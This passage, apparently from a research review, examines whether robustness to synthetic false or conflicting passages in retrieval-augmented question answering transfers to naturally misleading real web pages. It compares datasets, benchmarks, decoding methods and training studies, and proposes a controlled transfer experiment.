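Two crowdworkers then judged each piece of evidence, deciding whether it was relevant and, if so, whether it supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. Insufficient evidence could lean towards support or refutation, contradict itself or be neutral. Agreement between the crowdworkers was 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It ranged from 0.50 for claims from Northern Ireland to 0.80 for those from Factly, so the labels are less certain for some sources than others.

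About half of the retrieved evidence had no clear stance on the claim or was insufficient to settle it. Generated training sets contain little text of this kind, because filters such as Xie and colleagues' entailment check discard any passage that doesn't clearly support its answer. The retrieved evidence also conflicted for 451 of the claims (34%), with at least one piece supporting the claim and another refuting it.

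DRUID is a sample of real evidence, most of which may be accurate. A piece of evidence is misleading if it supports a false claim or refutes a true one, and researchers could use DRUID's labels to select such pieces. DRUID can't show how common false claims are, because Hagström and colleagues tried to balance the number of true, false and half-true claims.

Claims that need fact-checking are an extreme case, but search results also conflict on ordinary questions. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* took 1,510 questions that earlier annotators had judged unambiguous and retrieved up to ten Google results for each. An annotator considered each result separately and recorded the answers it would lead to. About 25% of the questions counted as conflicting, meaning that their results led to more than one answer.

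These questions averaged 2.47 different answers. At least half of the results supported the same answer for only 29% of the questions. A model trained on lists with one false passage among several true ones would therefore encounter harder cases in real searches.

Search results can conflict in this sense without any of them being false. When the researchers searched for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album, the results suggested July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s, some of which may be dates of different releases. The 25% is approximate, because only one annotator labeled each question. One of the researchers checked 50 questions and had moderate to good agreement with the annotators on whether there was a conflict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.615, where 1 is perfect). They chose the same correct answer in 88% of cases.

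Most of the conflicts were between different names, dates or places, which supports using entity substitution. However, the questions came from Natural Questions, whose answers are mostly short names and dates. Almost 40% of the questions beginning with "how" had conflicting results, compared with about 20% of those beginning with "who". The answers to "how" questions are often explanations, which entity substitution can't falsify.

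### Real evidence compared with synthetic evidence

Hagström and colleagues compared DRUID with two synthetic datasets that researchers often use to study how models treat evidence. CounterFact consists of single sentences made from templates. One of its claims is "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC", and the evidence either repeats this sentence or replaces the BBC with Google. Xie and colleagues built ConflictQA, mostly with passages written by ChatGPT. Hagström's team converted both datasets into pairs of claims and evidence so that all three had the same format.

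| | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the claims | templates filled with Wikidata facts | a language model | fact-checkers and a dataset on territorial disputes |
| Length of the evidence | shortest | in between | longest |
| Hedging words | very few | fewer than in DRUID | most |
| Clear stance | always | always | about half of the retrieved evidence |
| Conflict with Llama 3.1 8B's memory | 97.4% of supporting evidence | 71.2% of refuting evidence | 58.1% of supporting evidence |

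Real evidence also repeated fewer of the names in its claim, so a reader may have to work out that "the senator" in a news report is the person named in the claim. In the synthetic datasets, the evidence usually names its subject. ConflictQA resembled DRUID more closely than CounterFact did, so passages written by a language model seem to imitate real text better than filled-in templates do.

To measure conflicts between the evidence and the model's memory, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge each claim without the evidence. They counted a conflict if the model accepted a claim that the evidence refuted, or rejected one that the evidence supported. They conclude that such conflicts are less common in realistic settings than in synthetic datasets.

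That is probably true, but the three percentages aren't directly comparable. The ConflictQA figure covers refuting evidence, while the other two cover supporting evidence. The synthetic datasets were also meant to produce conflicts. In CounterFact, the supporting evidence repeats a deliberately falsified claim, so nearly all of it should conflict with the answers of a model that has learned the facts.

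A rate of 58.1% is still high, but it applies only to evidence that clearly supports a claim. Evidence without a clear stance can't conflict with memory under this definition, so at most about half of the retrieved evidence could conflict.

The claims in this comparison differ as well as the evidence. Political claims are longer and more complex than statements about someone's employer, which may explain some of the differences in the evidence. To isolate the effect of synthetic text, researchers would need both real and generated evidence for the same claims.

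### How far do models follow real evidence?

Hagström and colleagues also measured how much evidence changes a model's verdict. Their score, accumulated context usage (ACU), compares the probabilities that a model gives to "True", "False" and "None" with and without the evidence. If P₀ is the probability of a verdict t without evidence and P₁ is its probability with evidence, the change is

ΔP(t) = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − P₀) if the probability rises or stays the same, and

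ΔP(t) = (P₁ − P₀) / P₀ if it falls.

This expresses each change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. The score is then the average

ACU = ⅓ Σ D(t) · ΔP(t),

where D(t) is 1 for the verdict that the evidence supports and −1 for the other two.

Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and the other two verdicts 0.2 each. After it reads refuting evidence, "True" falls to 0.3, "None" falls to 0.1 and "False" rises to 0.6. As fractions of the largest possible change, these are −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. All three are in the direction the evidence supports, so the ACU is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5. A score of 1 means the model followed the evidence completely. A negative score means it moved away from what the evidence supports, which the researchers call context repulsion.

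ACU doesn't account for whether the evidence is true. A model that accepts a false page gets a high score, so a low score can mean that the model failed to use true evidence or that it correctly rejected false evidence.

On both synthetic datasets, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B followed supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence, and refuting evidence often produced negative scores. On DRUID, context repulsion was rare, but the models followed supporting evidence less than on the synthetic datasets. Synthetic evidence thus exaggerated the models' trust in supporting evidence and their resistance to refuting evidence. Both models are small and old, and Llama followed evidence more than Pythia did, so these differences may not be the same size in current systems.

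The researchers also looked for traits that predict whether a model will follow a piece of evidence. In ConflictQA, the best predictor for supporting evidence was how many words it shared with the claim. In DRUID, neither this overlap nor any other single trait of the text was a strong predictor. The source was a better one, with both models following refuting evidence more if it came from a fact-checking site. Such pages tend to be direct and to give several arguments, so a combination of traits may be responsible. These are only correlations, but they suggest that an effect found by varying one trait of a generated passage, such as its coherence, may be harder to find in real text.

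*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* also found that models show little resistance to real text. The researchers selected questions where a model's answer from memory was wrong and conflicted with the accompanying document. They then asked the questions again with that document, which always contains the correct answer.

Averaged over six datasets, Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer in 1.6% of cases, switched to the correct answer in 77.0% and gave a different wrong answer in 21.3%. Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, had nearly the same results (2.2%, 77.4% and 20.6%). The researchers report that the older models Longpre and colleagues tested with swapped names kept their original answers in up to 20% of cases on Natural Questions and up to 75% on NewsQA.

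The researchers attribute the difference to the real documents, but the two studies also differed in other ways. Longpre and colleagues started with questions that their models had answered correctly, while the models in the researchers' study had answered every question wrong. Wrong answers are often guesses, which a model may give up more easily than an answer it has learned. The models also differed in size and training.

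This is also the reverse of what robustness training addresses, because every document was correct and a model that believed everything it read would have done best. The result gives some reason to fear that models would follow a real document that is false, and it doesn't show that they can resist one.

When models did keep a wrong answer after reading a document, the document often mentioned that answer. For example, one passage says that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. A model that had answered "Beyoncé" before reading it kept that answer. Across the datasets, Llama 2 7B's wrong answer appeared in 32% to 88% of the documents that did not change its answer, compared with 5% to 28% of all documents.

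The researchers tested whether this was the cause by adding the model's wrong answer after the document, labeled "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, the share of wrong answers that Llama 2 7B kept rose from 1.4% to 12.5%. Real pages mention many names, so a model with a false belief can often find apparent support for it. Swapped passages don't usually create this problem, because the program removes every mention of the original answer.

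### Real posts that mislead models

The Reddit posts come from RAGuard, a dataset that Zeng and colleagues built to test models on naturally occurring misleading text. They took 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024 and reduced PolitiFact's six-point verdicts to "true" or "false". They then used Google to find up to ten Reddit posts for each claim, 16,331 in total.

GPT-4 judged each claim using one post at a time. The researchers labeled a post "supporting" if the verdict was correct and "misleading" if it was wrong. Posts that didn't help to decide the claim were "irrelevant". Of the posts, 16.4% were supporting, 11.1% misleading and 72.5% irrelevant.

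The table shows how accurately five models judged the claims, in percent. The middle columns give the results with posts that a retriever chose from the whole collection. The prompt included a warning that the posts might be irrelevant or incorrect.

| Model | No posts | One retrieved post | Five retrieved posts | One misleading post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 30.6 |
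| GPT-4o Mini | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 28.2 |

Every model scored 1.1 to 5.9 points lower with retrieved posts than without them. When given a misleading post, every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

The last column probably overstates how much the posts themselves mislead. Zeng and colleagues define misleading posts as ones that distort the facts through framing, omission or bias, but they label posts only by whether GPT-4 made a mistake. That mistake could have come from GPT-4's training, and the post could be accurate. Selecting posts that one model got wrong also makes low scores likely for other models. Only 30% of the claims have a misleading post, so the first and last columns don't cover the same claims, and those in the last column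 may be harder than average.

The middle columns avoid most of these problems because the retriever didn't use the labels, and they show a smaller but more believable loss of accuracy. When the number of retrieved posts increased from one to five, the share of claims with at least one misleading post rose from 21.3% to 44.8%. Yet three of the five models were more accurate with five posts, possibly because the extra posts also included useful information. The loss could be different in a search of the whole web, which would also return sources other than Reddit.

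### Are synthetic conflicts equally difficult?

Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *EnterpriseRAG* that synthetic conflicts can be about as hard as natural ones. Their benchmark uses real queries from company systems in China and tests whether models follow detailed instructions when the retrieved documents are poor. In 309 of its cases, the documents contradict each other. Only 27 of these conflicts occurred naturally, and a language model created the other 282 by changing a key fact in a real passage while keeping the topic and making the text sound natural.

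The table gives the average scores in percent.

| Measure | Natural | Synthetic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recognises the conflict | 36.0 | 32.2 | 0.120 |
| Response follows all instructions | 16.0 | 15.6 | 0.826 |
| Share of instructions followed | 79.3 | 76.7 | below 0.001 |
| Share of relevant information covered | 55.1 | 53.2 | 0.054 |
| Share of the response's claims that the documents support | 82.7 | 68.4 | below 0.001 |

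Miao and colleagues treat the first two measures as the core ones. Since neither difference is significant, they conclude that their synthetic conflicts are as difficult as real ones.

The sample is too small to support this. With 27 natural conflicts, each one counts for 3.7 percentage points, so the 3.8-point difference in recognition amounts to about one conflict. For a single model with these average scores, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −15 to +23 points, so natural conflicts could be considerably harder or easier to recognise.

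Averaging over several models only partly narrows the interval, because every model was tested on the same 27 conflicts. The p-values come from a test that compares 13 models' scores on the two kinds of conflict, so they indicate whether other models would show a similar difference on these conflicts, but not whether another 27 conflicts would give the same result.

The researchers also ran an equivalence test, a test of whether a difference is small enough to ignore. They set the limit at 20 percentage points in either direction, which for a synthetic score of 32.2% would allow a natural score anywhere from about 12% to 52%. The synthetic score for following all instructions is below 20%, so even a natural score of zero would be within the limit.

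The last measure in the table shows a much larger difference. About 32% of the claims in responses to synthetic conflicts had no support in the documents, compared with 17% for natural ones. The researchers attribute the higher rate to the engineered contradictions. This difference is uncertain too, because there were few natural conflicts, but it is evidence that the two kinds are not interchangeable.

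The findings of Miao and colleagues and of Hagström and colleagues could still both be right. The synthetic conflicts in EnterpriseRAG are edited versions of real passages on the same subjects, while CounterFact uses single sentences about unrelated facts. Editing real documents may preserve enough of their length and style to make the edited passages a closer substitute for naturally occurring errors.

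### Collecting natural conflicts for current models

The 491 real queries behind EnterpriseRAG produced only 27 natural conflicts, so waiting for them to occur is slow. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, instead look for questions on which a model is confidently wrong and let it search for the answer. They use three existing sets of difficult questions that require several steps of research: GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp. They select a question for a particular model if it meets three conditions:

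1. The model gives an answer without using any tools.
2. When asked whether it stands by that answer, it says yes.
3. The answer is wrong. A program compares it with the reference answer, and GPT-5 checks that the two aren't the same answer in different words.

The second condition removes many guesses. GPT-5 answered 1,223 of the 1,266 BrowseComp questions without tools but stood by only 58 of its answers, of which 51 were wrong. Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B, a much smaller model, stood by 955 answers, and 940 questions met all three conditions. Researchers therefore have to repeat the selection for every model, and they get fewer cases from a model that stands by fewer of its answers.

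The model then works on the question as an agent that can search the web and use other tools. Any conflict comes from what the agent finds or from its own earlier statements, so nobody has to write the conflicting text. But the method doesn't guarantee a conflict, since the agent may never find a page that contradicts its belief.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues use questions that the model answered correctly or had no firm belief about, which may differ in difficulty from those it had false beliefs about. On MoNaCo, an agent using GPT-5 scored 30.1% when the model started with a false belief and 50.2% on the comparison questions. On BrowseComp, the scores were nearly equal (29.4% and 28.3%). On GAIA, an agent using Qwen3.5-9B did better with false beliefs, at 63.6% against 31.9%, but the false-belief score comes from only 11 questions.

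This method, too, relies on the model being wrong. To study resistance to false documents, researchers would need cases in which a model is confidently right and a real page contradicts it. They could start with the comparison questions. GPT-5 stood by a correct answer to 308 of the 694 MoNaCo questions, and researchers could search the web for pages that answer these 308 differently. They would then have to check whether each page is wrong, out of date or about something else.

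## Does robustness learned on synthetic passages carry over to natural errors?

Researchers usually test a reader on false passages that closely resemble the ones it trained on. A good score doesn't show how the reader would handle a real web page that names the wrong founder of a company. That depends on transfer, which is how much of the improvement from training remains when the test passages were produced differently from the training passages. The table lists four kinds of test, starting with the one closest to the training data.

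| What is new in the test | Training passages | Test passages |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | name swaps for one set of questions | name swaps for another set |
| The generating model | rewrites by one language model | rewrites by another model |
| The production method | name swaps | rewrites |
| The origin of the error | manufactured passages | real pages that call Leslie Wexner the founder of Victoria's Secret |

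### New questions

Hong and colleagues trained their discriminator on Natural Questions passages with swapped names and tested it on TriviaQA passages with swapped names. The table gives its F1 on both datasets.

| Passages altered | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 74.1 | 67.3 |
| 25% | 77.4 | 70.6 |
| 35% | 80.2 | 72.6 |

The discriminator kept about nine tenths of its score at every rate. The two samples contained nearly the same number of altered passages (453 of 1,280 in both at the highest rate), so their frequency can't explain the drop. The reader's answers to the new questions also improved.

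This is the easiest kind of transfer, because any trace that the name-swapping program leaves was present in both training and testing.

### A new generating model

Hong and colleagues generated the training passages with GPT-3.5-turbo and the test passages with GPT-4, whose passages they expected to be harder to resist. The table shows FiD's exact match on 256 questions from each dataset, with and without the discriminator. All the training questions came from Natural Questions, so in the TriviaQA columns both the generator and the source of the questions differ from training.

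| Passages altered | Natural Questions, without | Natural Questions, with | TriviaQA, without | TriviaQA, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5 | 62.5 | 61.7 | 60.9 |
| 15% | 50.8 | 52.0 | 54.3 | 60.6 |
| 25% | 39.1 | 41.4 | 48.8 | 53.5 |
| 35% | 28.5 | 30.1 | 35.9 | 48.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 55.8 |

The average gain was 1.3 points on Natural Questions and 5.6 on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, the gains at the three alteration rates amount to three, six and four questions. Hong and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of this size could come from variation between training runs. The TriviaQA gains, of 16, 12 and 31 questions, are less likely to be due to chance.

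The gain was larger on TriviaQA, even though the questions were new and the discriminator caught fewer of the altered passages. This is probably because more true passages were left to read. At the highest rate, the Natural Questions sample still had about 160 unaltered passages containing an answer that could have been replaced (0.6 per question), while the TriviaQA sample had about 410 (1.6 per question). A reader that learns to discount a false passage benefits only if it can find the answer somewhere else, so the size of a robustness gain depends on the test set as well as on what the model has learned.

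These figures don't show how much the change of generator lowered the reader's performance. To measure that, Hong and colleagues would have had to test the same reader on new passages by GPT-3.5-turbo too. Their results for swapped passages are a poor substitute, because those readers trained on up to 50 passages per question instead of 20. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the reader without the discriminator had trained on altered passages. If it hadn't, exposure to such passages in training, rather than the discriminator, might account for part of the gain.

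Hong and colleagues also gave the discriminator's verdicts to GPT-3.5, which had no extra training. GPT-3.5's own verdicts were close to guesses, but replacing them with the discriminator's much better ones added only 0.8 to 2.0 points on Natural Questions, depending on the rate, and 3.9 to 8.2 on TriviaQA.

The discriminator made GPT-3.5 more robust, but the model would often still have done better without retrieval. When it was given the discriminator's verdicts and a quarter of the passages had been rewritten, it scored 30.1 on Natural Questions and 61.7 on TriviaQA, compared with 32.0 and 64.1 with no documents.

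### A new production method

Hong and colleagues tested whether training on one kind of false passage helps with another. They fine-tuned the discriminator on swapped passages, rewritten passages, or both, then scored the reader's answers on each kind of test passage. The discriminator trained on both kinds could handle both, and they conclude that handling different kinds of alteration requires joint training.

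The joint training set combined the two single-method sets, so it probably contained more altered passages than either one alone. A fairer comparison would halve each set before combining them, to separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of quantity.

If Hong and colleagues are right that a model needs training on each kind of false passage, this is discouraging for robustness to natural errors. Joint training succeeds by making both test methods familiar, but no training set can cover every way that real pages go wrong. A more informative test would use several methods of producing false passages and leave one out of training. For example, a model could train on swaps, rewrites and added contradictions, then face passages that only hint at a wrong answer.

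Other results suggest that changing how the misleading text is made can remove most of the gain from training on it. In Jia and Liang's experiment, training on misleading sentences helped little when the test sentences were placed at the start of the paragraph and used new made-up answers. Nearly the same program produced both versions, so they differed much less than a generated passage differs from a real page.

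### Ordinary search results

Some researchers train on altered passages and also test on unaltered search results. These results contain whatever errors Wikipedia has, but most of the unhelpful results are irrelevant rather than false.

Kim trained two versions of the compressor that summarises retrieved passages, one with false passages in its training data and one without. Llama 3.1 8B then answered questions from the summaries. The table gives exact-match scores on the original search results and on a copy in which Kim falsified some passages with the same gap-filling method.

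| Test set | Documents | Trained without false passages | Trained with false passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | original | 35.15 | 34.79 | −0.36 |
| Natural Questions | altered | 32.54 | 32.68 | +0.14 |
| TriviaQA | original | 58.57 | 58.20 | −0.37 |
| TriviaQA | altered | 57.38 | 57.31 | −0.07 |
| PopQA | original | 44.10 | 45.60 | +1.50 |
| PopQA | altered | 41.82 | 44.39 | +2.57 |

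Kim emphasises that training on false passages reduced the drop in scores from the original documents to the altered ones. This happened on all three datasets, but a smaller drop doesn't always mean higher scores. On TriviaQA, exact match fell by 0.89 points instead of 1.19, yet the compressor trained on false passages scored lower on both the original and the altered documents. The training clearly helped only on PopQA, where it raised scores on both.

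The training used by Amiraz and colleagues also slightly lowered accuracy with ordinary search results. They argue for using both retrieved and generated passages, because retrieved ones are closer to what a deployed system will receive and generated ones can cover rare kinds of distraction. This is plausible, but they didn't test the two kinds separately.

Their measurements do help in designing a test. Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results distracted models more than those further down, and reranking the results with a second model made the top ones even more distracting. Irrelevant passages that a good search system ranks highly also tend to mislead the model that reads them. A test that draws its real passages at random, or from a weak search system, will therefore be too easy.

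### Conflicting health advice

The most direct comparison of synthetic and real training data comes from a related task. In *Scope of Pre-trained Language Models for Detecting Conflicting Health Information*, Gatto, Basak and Preum (2022) trained models to decide whether two pieces of health advice conflict. They distinguish four kinds of conflict:

- In a direct conflict, one statement recommends what the other advises against.
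- In a temporal conflict, the statements disagree about when to do something, such as drinking plenty of fluids but not before bed.
- In a conditional conflict, the statements clash only under some condition, such as taking a particular drug.
- In a sub-typical conflict, the statements concern different types of the same thing, such as milk in general and full-fat milk.

The 2,006 real pairs came from health websites, apps and drug guidelines. For the 1,897 synthetic pairs, crowdworkers received a real statement and wrote a second one that conflicted with it in a specified way. For example, a worker given "Drink less alcohol" might write "Drink less alcohol if you suffer from heart disease". The workers' advice was often medically wrong, but a research assistant checked that each pair had the specified kind of conflict.

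The training sets were almost the same size, with 1,398 real pairs and 1,427 synthetic ones. The table gives the F1 of DeBERTa-v3, the best model tested, on 608 held-out real pairs. Each score is an average of three runs.

| Kind of conflict | Random guessing | Trained on real | Trained on synthetic | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Temporal | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
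| Conditional | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Sub-typical | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Training on synthetic pairs alone transferred poorly to real ones. The model scored below random guessing on direct and conditional conflicts. It did much better on temporal conflicts, probably because phrases such as "before bed" signal them in both real and synthetic advice. Training on synthetic pairs worked better than training on real pairs only for sub-typical conflicts.

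Adding the synthetic pairs to the real ones raised DeBERTa's score on every kind of conflict, although the gain on temporal conflicts was tiny. But it lowered BERT's F1 on direct conflicts from 0.49 to 0.38 and RoBERTa's from 0.62 to 0.51. Gatto and colleagues point out that real direct conflicts averaged 86 tokens and synthetic ones only 55, so the synthetic pairs gave these models little training in connecting distant parts of a text.

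The combined set was twice as large, so some of DeBERTa's improvement could have come from the extra data. However, doubling the real set automatically didn't have the same effect. Gatto and colleagues tried paraphrasing statements, translating them into German and back, and having GPT-Neo, an early open language model, write new ones. With GPT-Neo's examples, F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.62 on direct conflicts, from 0.40 to 0.25 on conditional ones and from 0.69 to 0.57 on temporal ones, but rose slightly on sub-typical ones. GPT-Neo's output was often incoherent, so a current model would probably do better.

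Testing only on synthetic pairs would have hidden much of the difficulty. Across the four kinds of conflict, the DeBERTa models trained on both kinds of data averaged an F1 of about 0.83 on synthetic pairs but 0.59 on real ones. Crowdworkers often made a conditional conflict by adding an "if" clause to the original statement, which a model can recognise easily. Real advice may express a condition without "if", as in "Don't exercise on an empty stomach".

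Gatto and colleagues tested another form of transfer using MNLI, a large dataset in which annotators wrote contradictions on request. A DeBERTa model trained only on MNLI detected real direct conflicts moderately well, with an F1 of 0.53, but its F1 on other kinds of conflict was at most 0.12. The other kinds don't fit MNLI's definition of a contradiction, so the low scores are unsurprising.

Training first on MNLI and then on the health pairs raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.81 on temporal conflicts and from 0.53 to 0.69 on conditional ones, but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.69 on direct conflicts and from 0.36 to 0.29 on sub-typical ones. Training on manufactured contradictions can therefore improve performance on some real conflicts and reduce it on others.

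The study is limited as evidence about RAG. Its models only had to detect a conflict, while a RAG reader has the harder task of also deciding which side is right and answering a question. Both statements in a conflicting pair can also be correct, people wrote the synthetic text, and the models were small by current standards. Synthetic examples worked best alongside real ones, and their benefit depended on whether they contained the signals that matter in real text. This pattern probably carries over to RAG.

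### Better reading is not resistance

Models trained on false passages can improve on real text for a reason unrelated to resisting errors. Köksal and colleagues trained a T5 model on invented documents, and it improved on five of six question-answering datasets outside its training data. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Test set | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on invented documents |
|---|---|---|
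| SQuAD | 79.6 | 81.7 |
| Natural Questions | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| HotpotQA | 69.4 | 73.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 63.4 | 69.5 |
| Adversarial SQuAD questions | 42.1 | 44.9 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 53.2 | 53.2 |

This is good evidence that a skill learned from machine-written passages can carry over to real documents. The effect also held for T5 models from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, with relative gains of 4.5% to 8.0%. Combining the invented documents with the original TriviaQA data kept nearly all the gain and avoided a drop in performance on TriviaQA.

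The six test sets measure whether a model can find the answer in a passage and repeat it. Their passages are meant to support the reference answers, and even the adversarial set consists of difficult questions rather than false documents. A model that treats every passage as true can therefore do very well on all six.

The same is true of Longpre and colleagues' gain on news questions, which they attribute to the reader giving priority to the passage. This leads to the right answer when the news article is true, but it also makes the reader answer wrongly when the article is false.

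A simple model makes the difference clear. Suppose a reader gives the passage's answer with probability f and otherwise answers from memory, which is correct with probability m. If a share r of the passages is correct, the reader's expected accuracy is

A = f·r + (1 − f)·m.

Following the passage more often raises a reader's accuracy if passages are correct more often than its memory, and lowers it if they are correct less often. Suppose a reader's memory is correct 30% of the time, and training raises how often it follows the passage from 70% to 95%. The same training then raises accuracy from 79% to 96.5% if every passage is true, and lowers it from 9% to 1.5% if every passage is false.

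Resistance training carries the opposite risk, so researchers need to report results for both true and false passages. A real gain in judgement would mean following true passages more often than false ones, and a single value of f can't show that difference.

Köksal and colleagues also came close to testing whether the quality of the generator matters when they replaced PaLM 2-L with the smaller PaLM 2-S to write the documents, keeping PaLM 2-L as the filter and using the same number of examples. Average F1 on the six datasets was 66.0 with the smaller generator and 65.7 with the larger one. The weaker generator was good enough for teaching a model to follow a passage, but it may not be for teaching it to resist a false one. This is because a model can follow an implausible passage as easily as a plausible one, but needs practice with plausible falsehoods to learn to reject them.

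### Methods that work better on swapped passages

Decoding methods, which change how a model generates its answer without training it, offer another way to compare synthetic and real conflicts. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests several of these methods, which are meant to make a model follow its passage.

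One is context-aware decoding (CAD). At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token twice, once without the passage (p₁) and once with it (p₂). With the setting that Yuan and colleagues used, CAD scores a token y by

log p₂(y) + [log p₂(y) − log p₁(y)].

The term in brackets is positive for tokens that the passage makes more likely, so CAD amplifies the passage's influence. Yuan and colleagues tested CAD on swapped passages from Longpre and colleagues' framework and on three ordinary datasets. They split the ordinary questions by whether the passage conflicted with the model's own knowledge. The table gives the results for Llama 2 13B, as accuracy for StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions and exact match for the rest.

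| Test data | Normal decoding | CAD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped passages | 61.67 | 68.76 | +7.09 |
| Natural Questions, conflict | 38.45 | 40.53 | +2.08 |
| Natural Questions, no conflict | 73.05 | 67.50 | −5.55 |
| SQuAD, conflict | 48.78 | 51.64 | +2.86 |
| SQuAD, no conflict | 80.50 | 78.53 | −1.97 |
| StrategyQA, conflict | 57.36 | 77.31 | +19.95 |
| StrategyQA, no conflict | 96.54 | 89.33 | −7.21 |

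On Natural Questions overall, the gain was only 0.31 points. Judging from the scores, about 77% of the questions involved a conflict, so gains on those questions added 1.6 points to the total and losses on the rest subtracted 1.3. A test of only swapped passages can't reveal these losses, because it has no questions where the passage matches the model's own answer.

CAD helped less with real conflicts than with swapped ones even on Natural Questions and SQuAD questions that all involved a conflict, so the mixture isn't the whole explanation. StrategyQA is an exception, where the gain on real conflicts was much larger than the gain on swapped passages. Synthetic conflicts therefore don't always exaggerate a method's benefit, and the difference may depend on the kind of question and on the model's beliefs. In the real conflicts, the model didn't know enough to answer correctly, whereas a swapped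 passage can contradict a fact it knows well.

Yuan and colleagues' own method tries to amplify the passage's influence only where there is a conflict. It compares how surprising a token is with the passage to how uncertain the model was without it, and treats an unusually large or small difference as a sign of conflict. On Natural Questions examples without a conflict, exact match fell by 0.68 points instead of 5.55. The overall gains for Llama 2 13B were still much smaller on Natural Questions (0.94) and SQuAD (2.64) than on swapped passages (6.63).

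The advantage of CAD also disappeared when the passages came from a real search. When Yuan and colleagues used the top retrieved passage for questions that involved a conflict, normal decoding scored 16.80 and CAD scored 16.23. They conclude that researchers can't verify a decoding method on counterfactual data alone. The same caution applies to training. However, they were trying to make models follow passages, and the real passages in their main test contained the correct answers.

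### The missing experiment

None of these experiments trains a RAG reader to resist manufactured passages and then measures its resistance to real pages that are wrong. Nor does any of them vary the realism of the training passages while keeping everything else equal. One experiment could do both:

1. Choose a set of questions and one plausible wrong answer to each. Use the same wrong answers throughout, so that the comparison isn't between good and bad choices of answer.
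2. Make several training sets that differ in realism. One could use simple name swaps, another swaps with corrected surnames and pronouns, a third rewrites by a language model and a fourth rewrites by people. An additional set with only true passages would serve as the baseline.
3. Match the sets in number of examples, share of false passages, passage length and position in the list. Rewrite some true passages in the same way as the false ones, so that the style doesn't reveal the label.
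4. Train the same reader on each set, with the true answer as the target, and repeat the training several times from different random starting points.
5. Test every reader on new passages from its own production method, on passages from the other methods, and on real pages, both false and true.

If G_syn is the gain over the baseline on new passages from the reader's own production method and G_nat is the gain on natural errors, the share that transfers is

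T = G_nat / G_syn.

A reader that gains 12 points on manufactured passages and 3 on real errors has a T of 0.25. The ratio is useful only when G_syn, the gain on manufactured passages, is large enough to measure reliably. It should also be reported with the reader's accuracy on true pages, because a reader that had learned to reject true and false passages alike could still get a high T.

The results would help researchers decide where to focus their effort. If T rises with realism, more realistic passages are worth their cost. If T is about the same for swaps and human rewrites, researchers could use swaps, which are cheaper, and collect more questions. If every reader does well on the kind of passage it was trained on but gains nothing on real errors, the readers have probably learned shortcuts.

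An additional reader trained on real errors, like the model that Gatto and colleagues trained on real health advice, would be a useful comparison. Without it, a small gain on real pages could mean either that the synthetic passages were poor or that the errors are hard to resist whatever the training. The experiment should also show each false page once alone and once beside a true page. The reader can compare the two pages when both are present, but it can resist a false page shown alone only if it already knows the answer or recognises some sign of unreliability.

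The test would need more questions than most of the samples described here. Suppose exactly one of two readers is right on 20% of the questions. Researchers would then need about 625 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. With 256 questions, the size of Hong and colleagues' development samples, they could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more.

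Finding the real pages is the hardest part. DRUID and RAGuard are a starting point, but they contain claims to judge rather than questions to answer, so the training data would need to take the same form. People would also have to check that each RAGuard post is really misleading, because its label depends on GPT-4 making a mistake. Collecting new material is slow. Gatto and colleagues annotated 5,393 statements from health websites, of which 2,715 contained advice, and found very few useful conflicts among them.

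Some of this labeling would also help estimate how much of the web is misleading. Hong and colleagues argue that one could make this estimate by sampling the web, and they use this argument to defend having the same share of altered passages in training and testing. People would have to identify real errors in the sampled documents, and the pages they identified could then become the test set.
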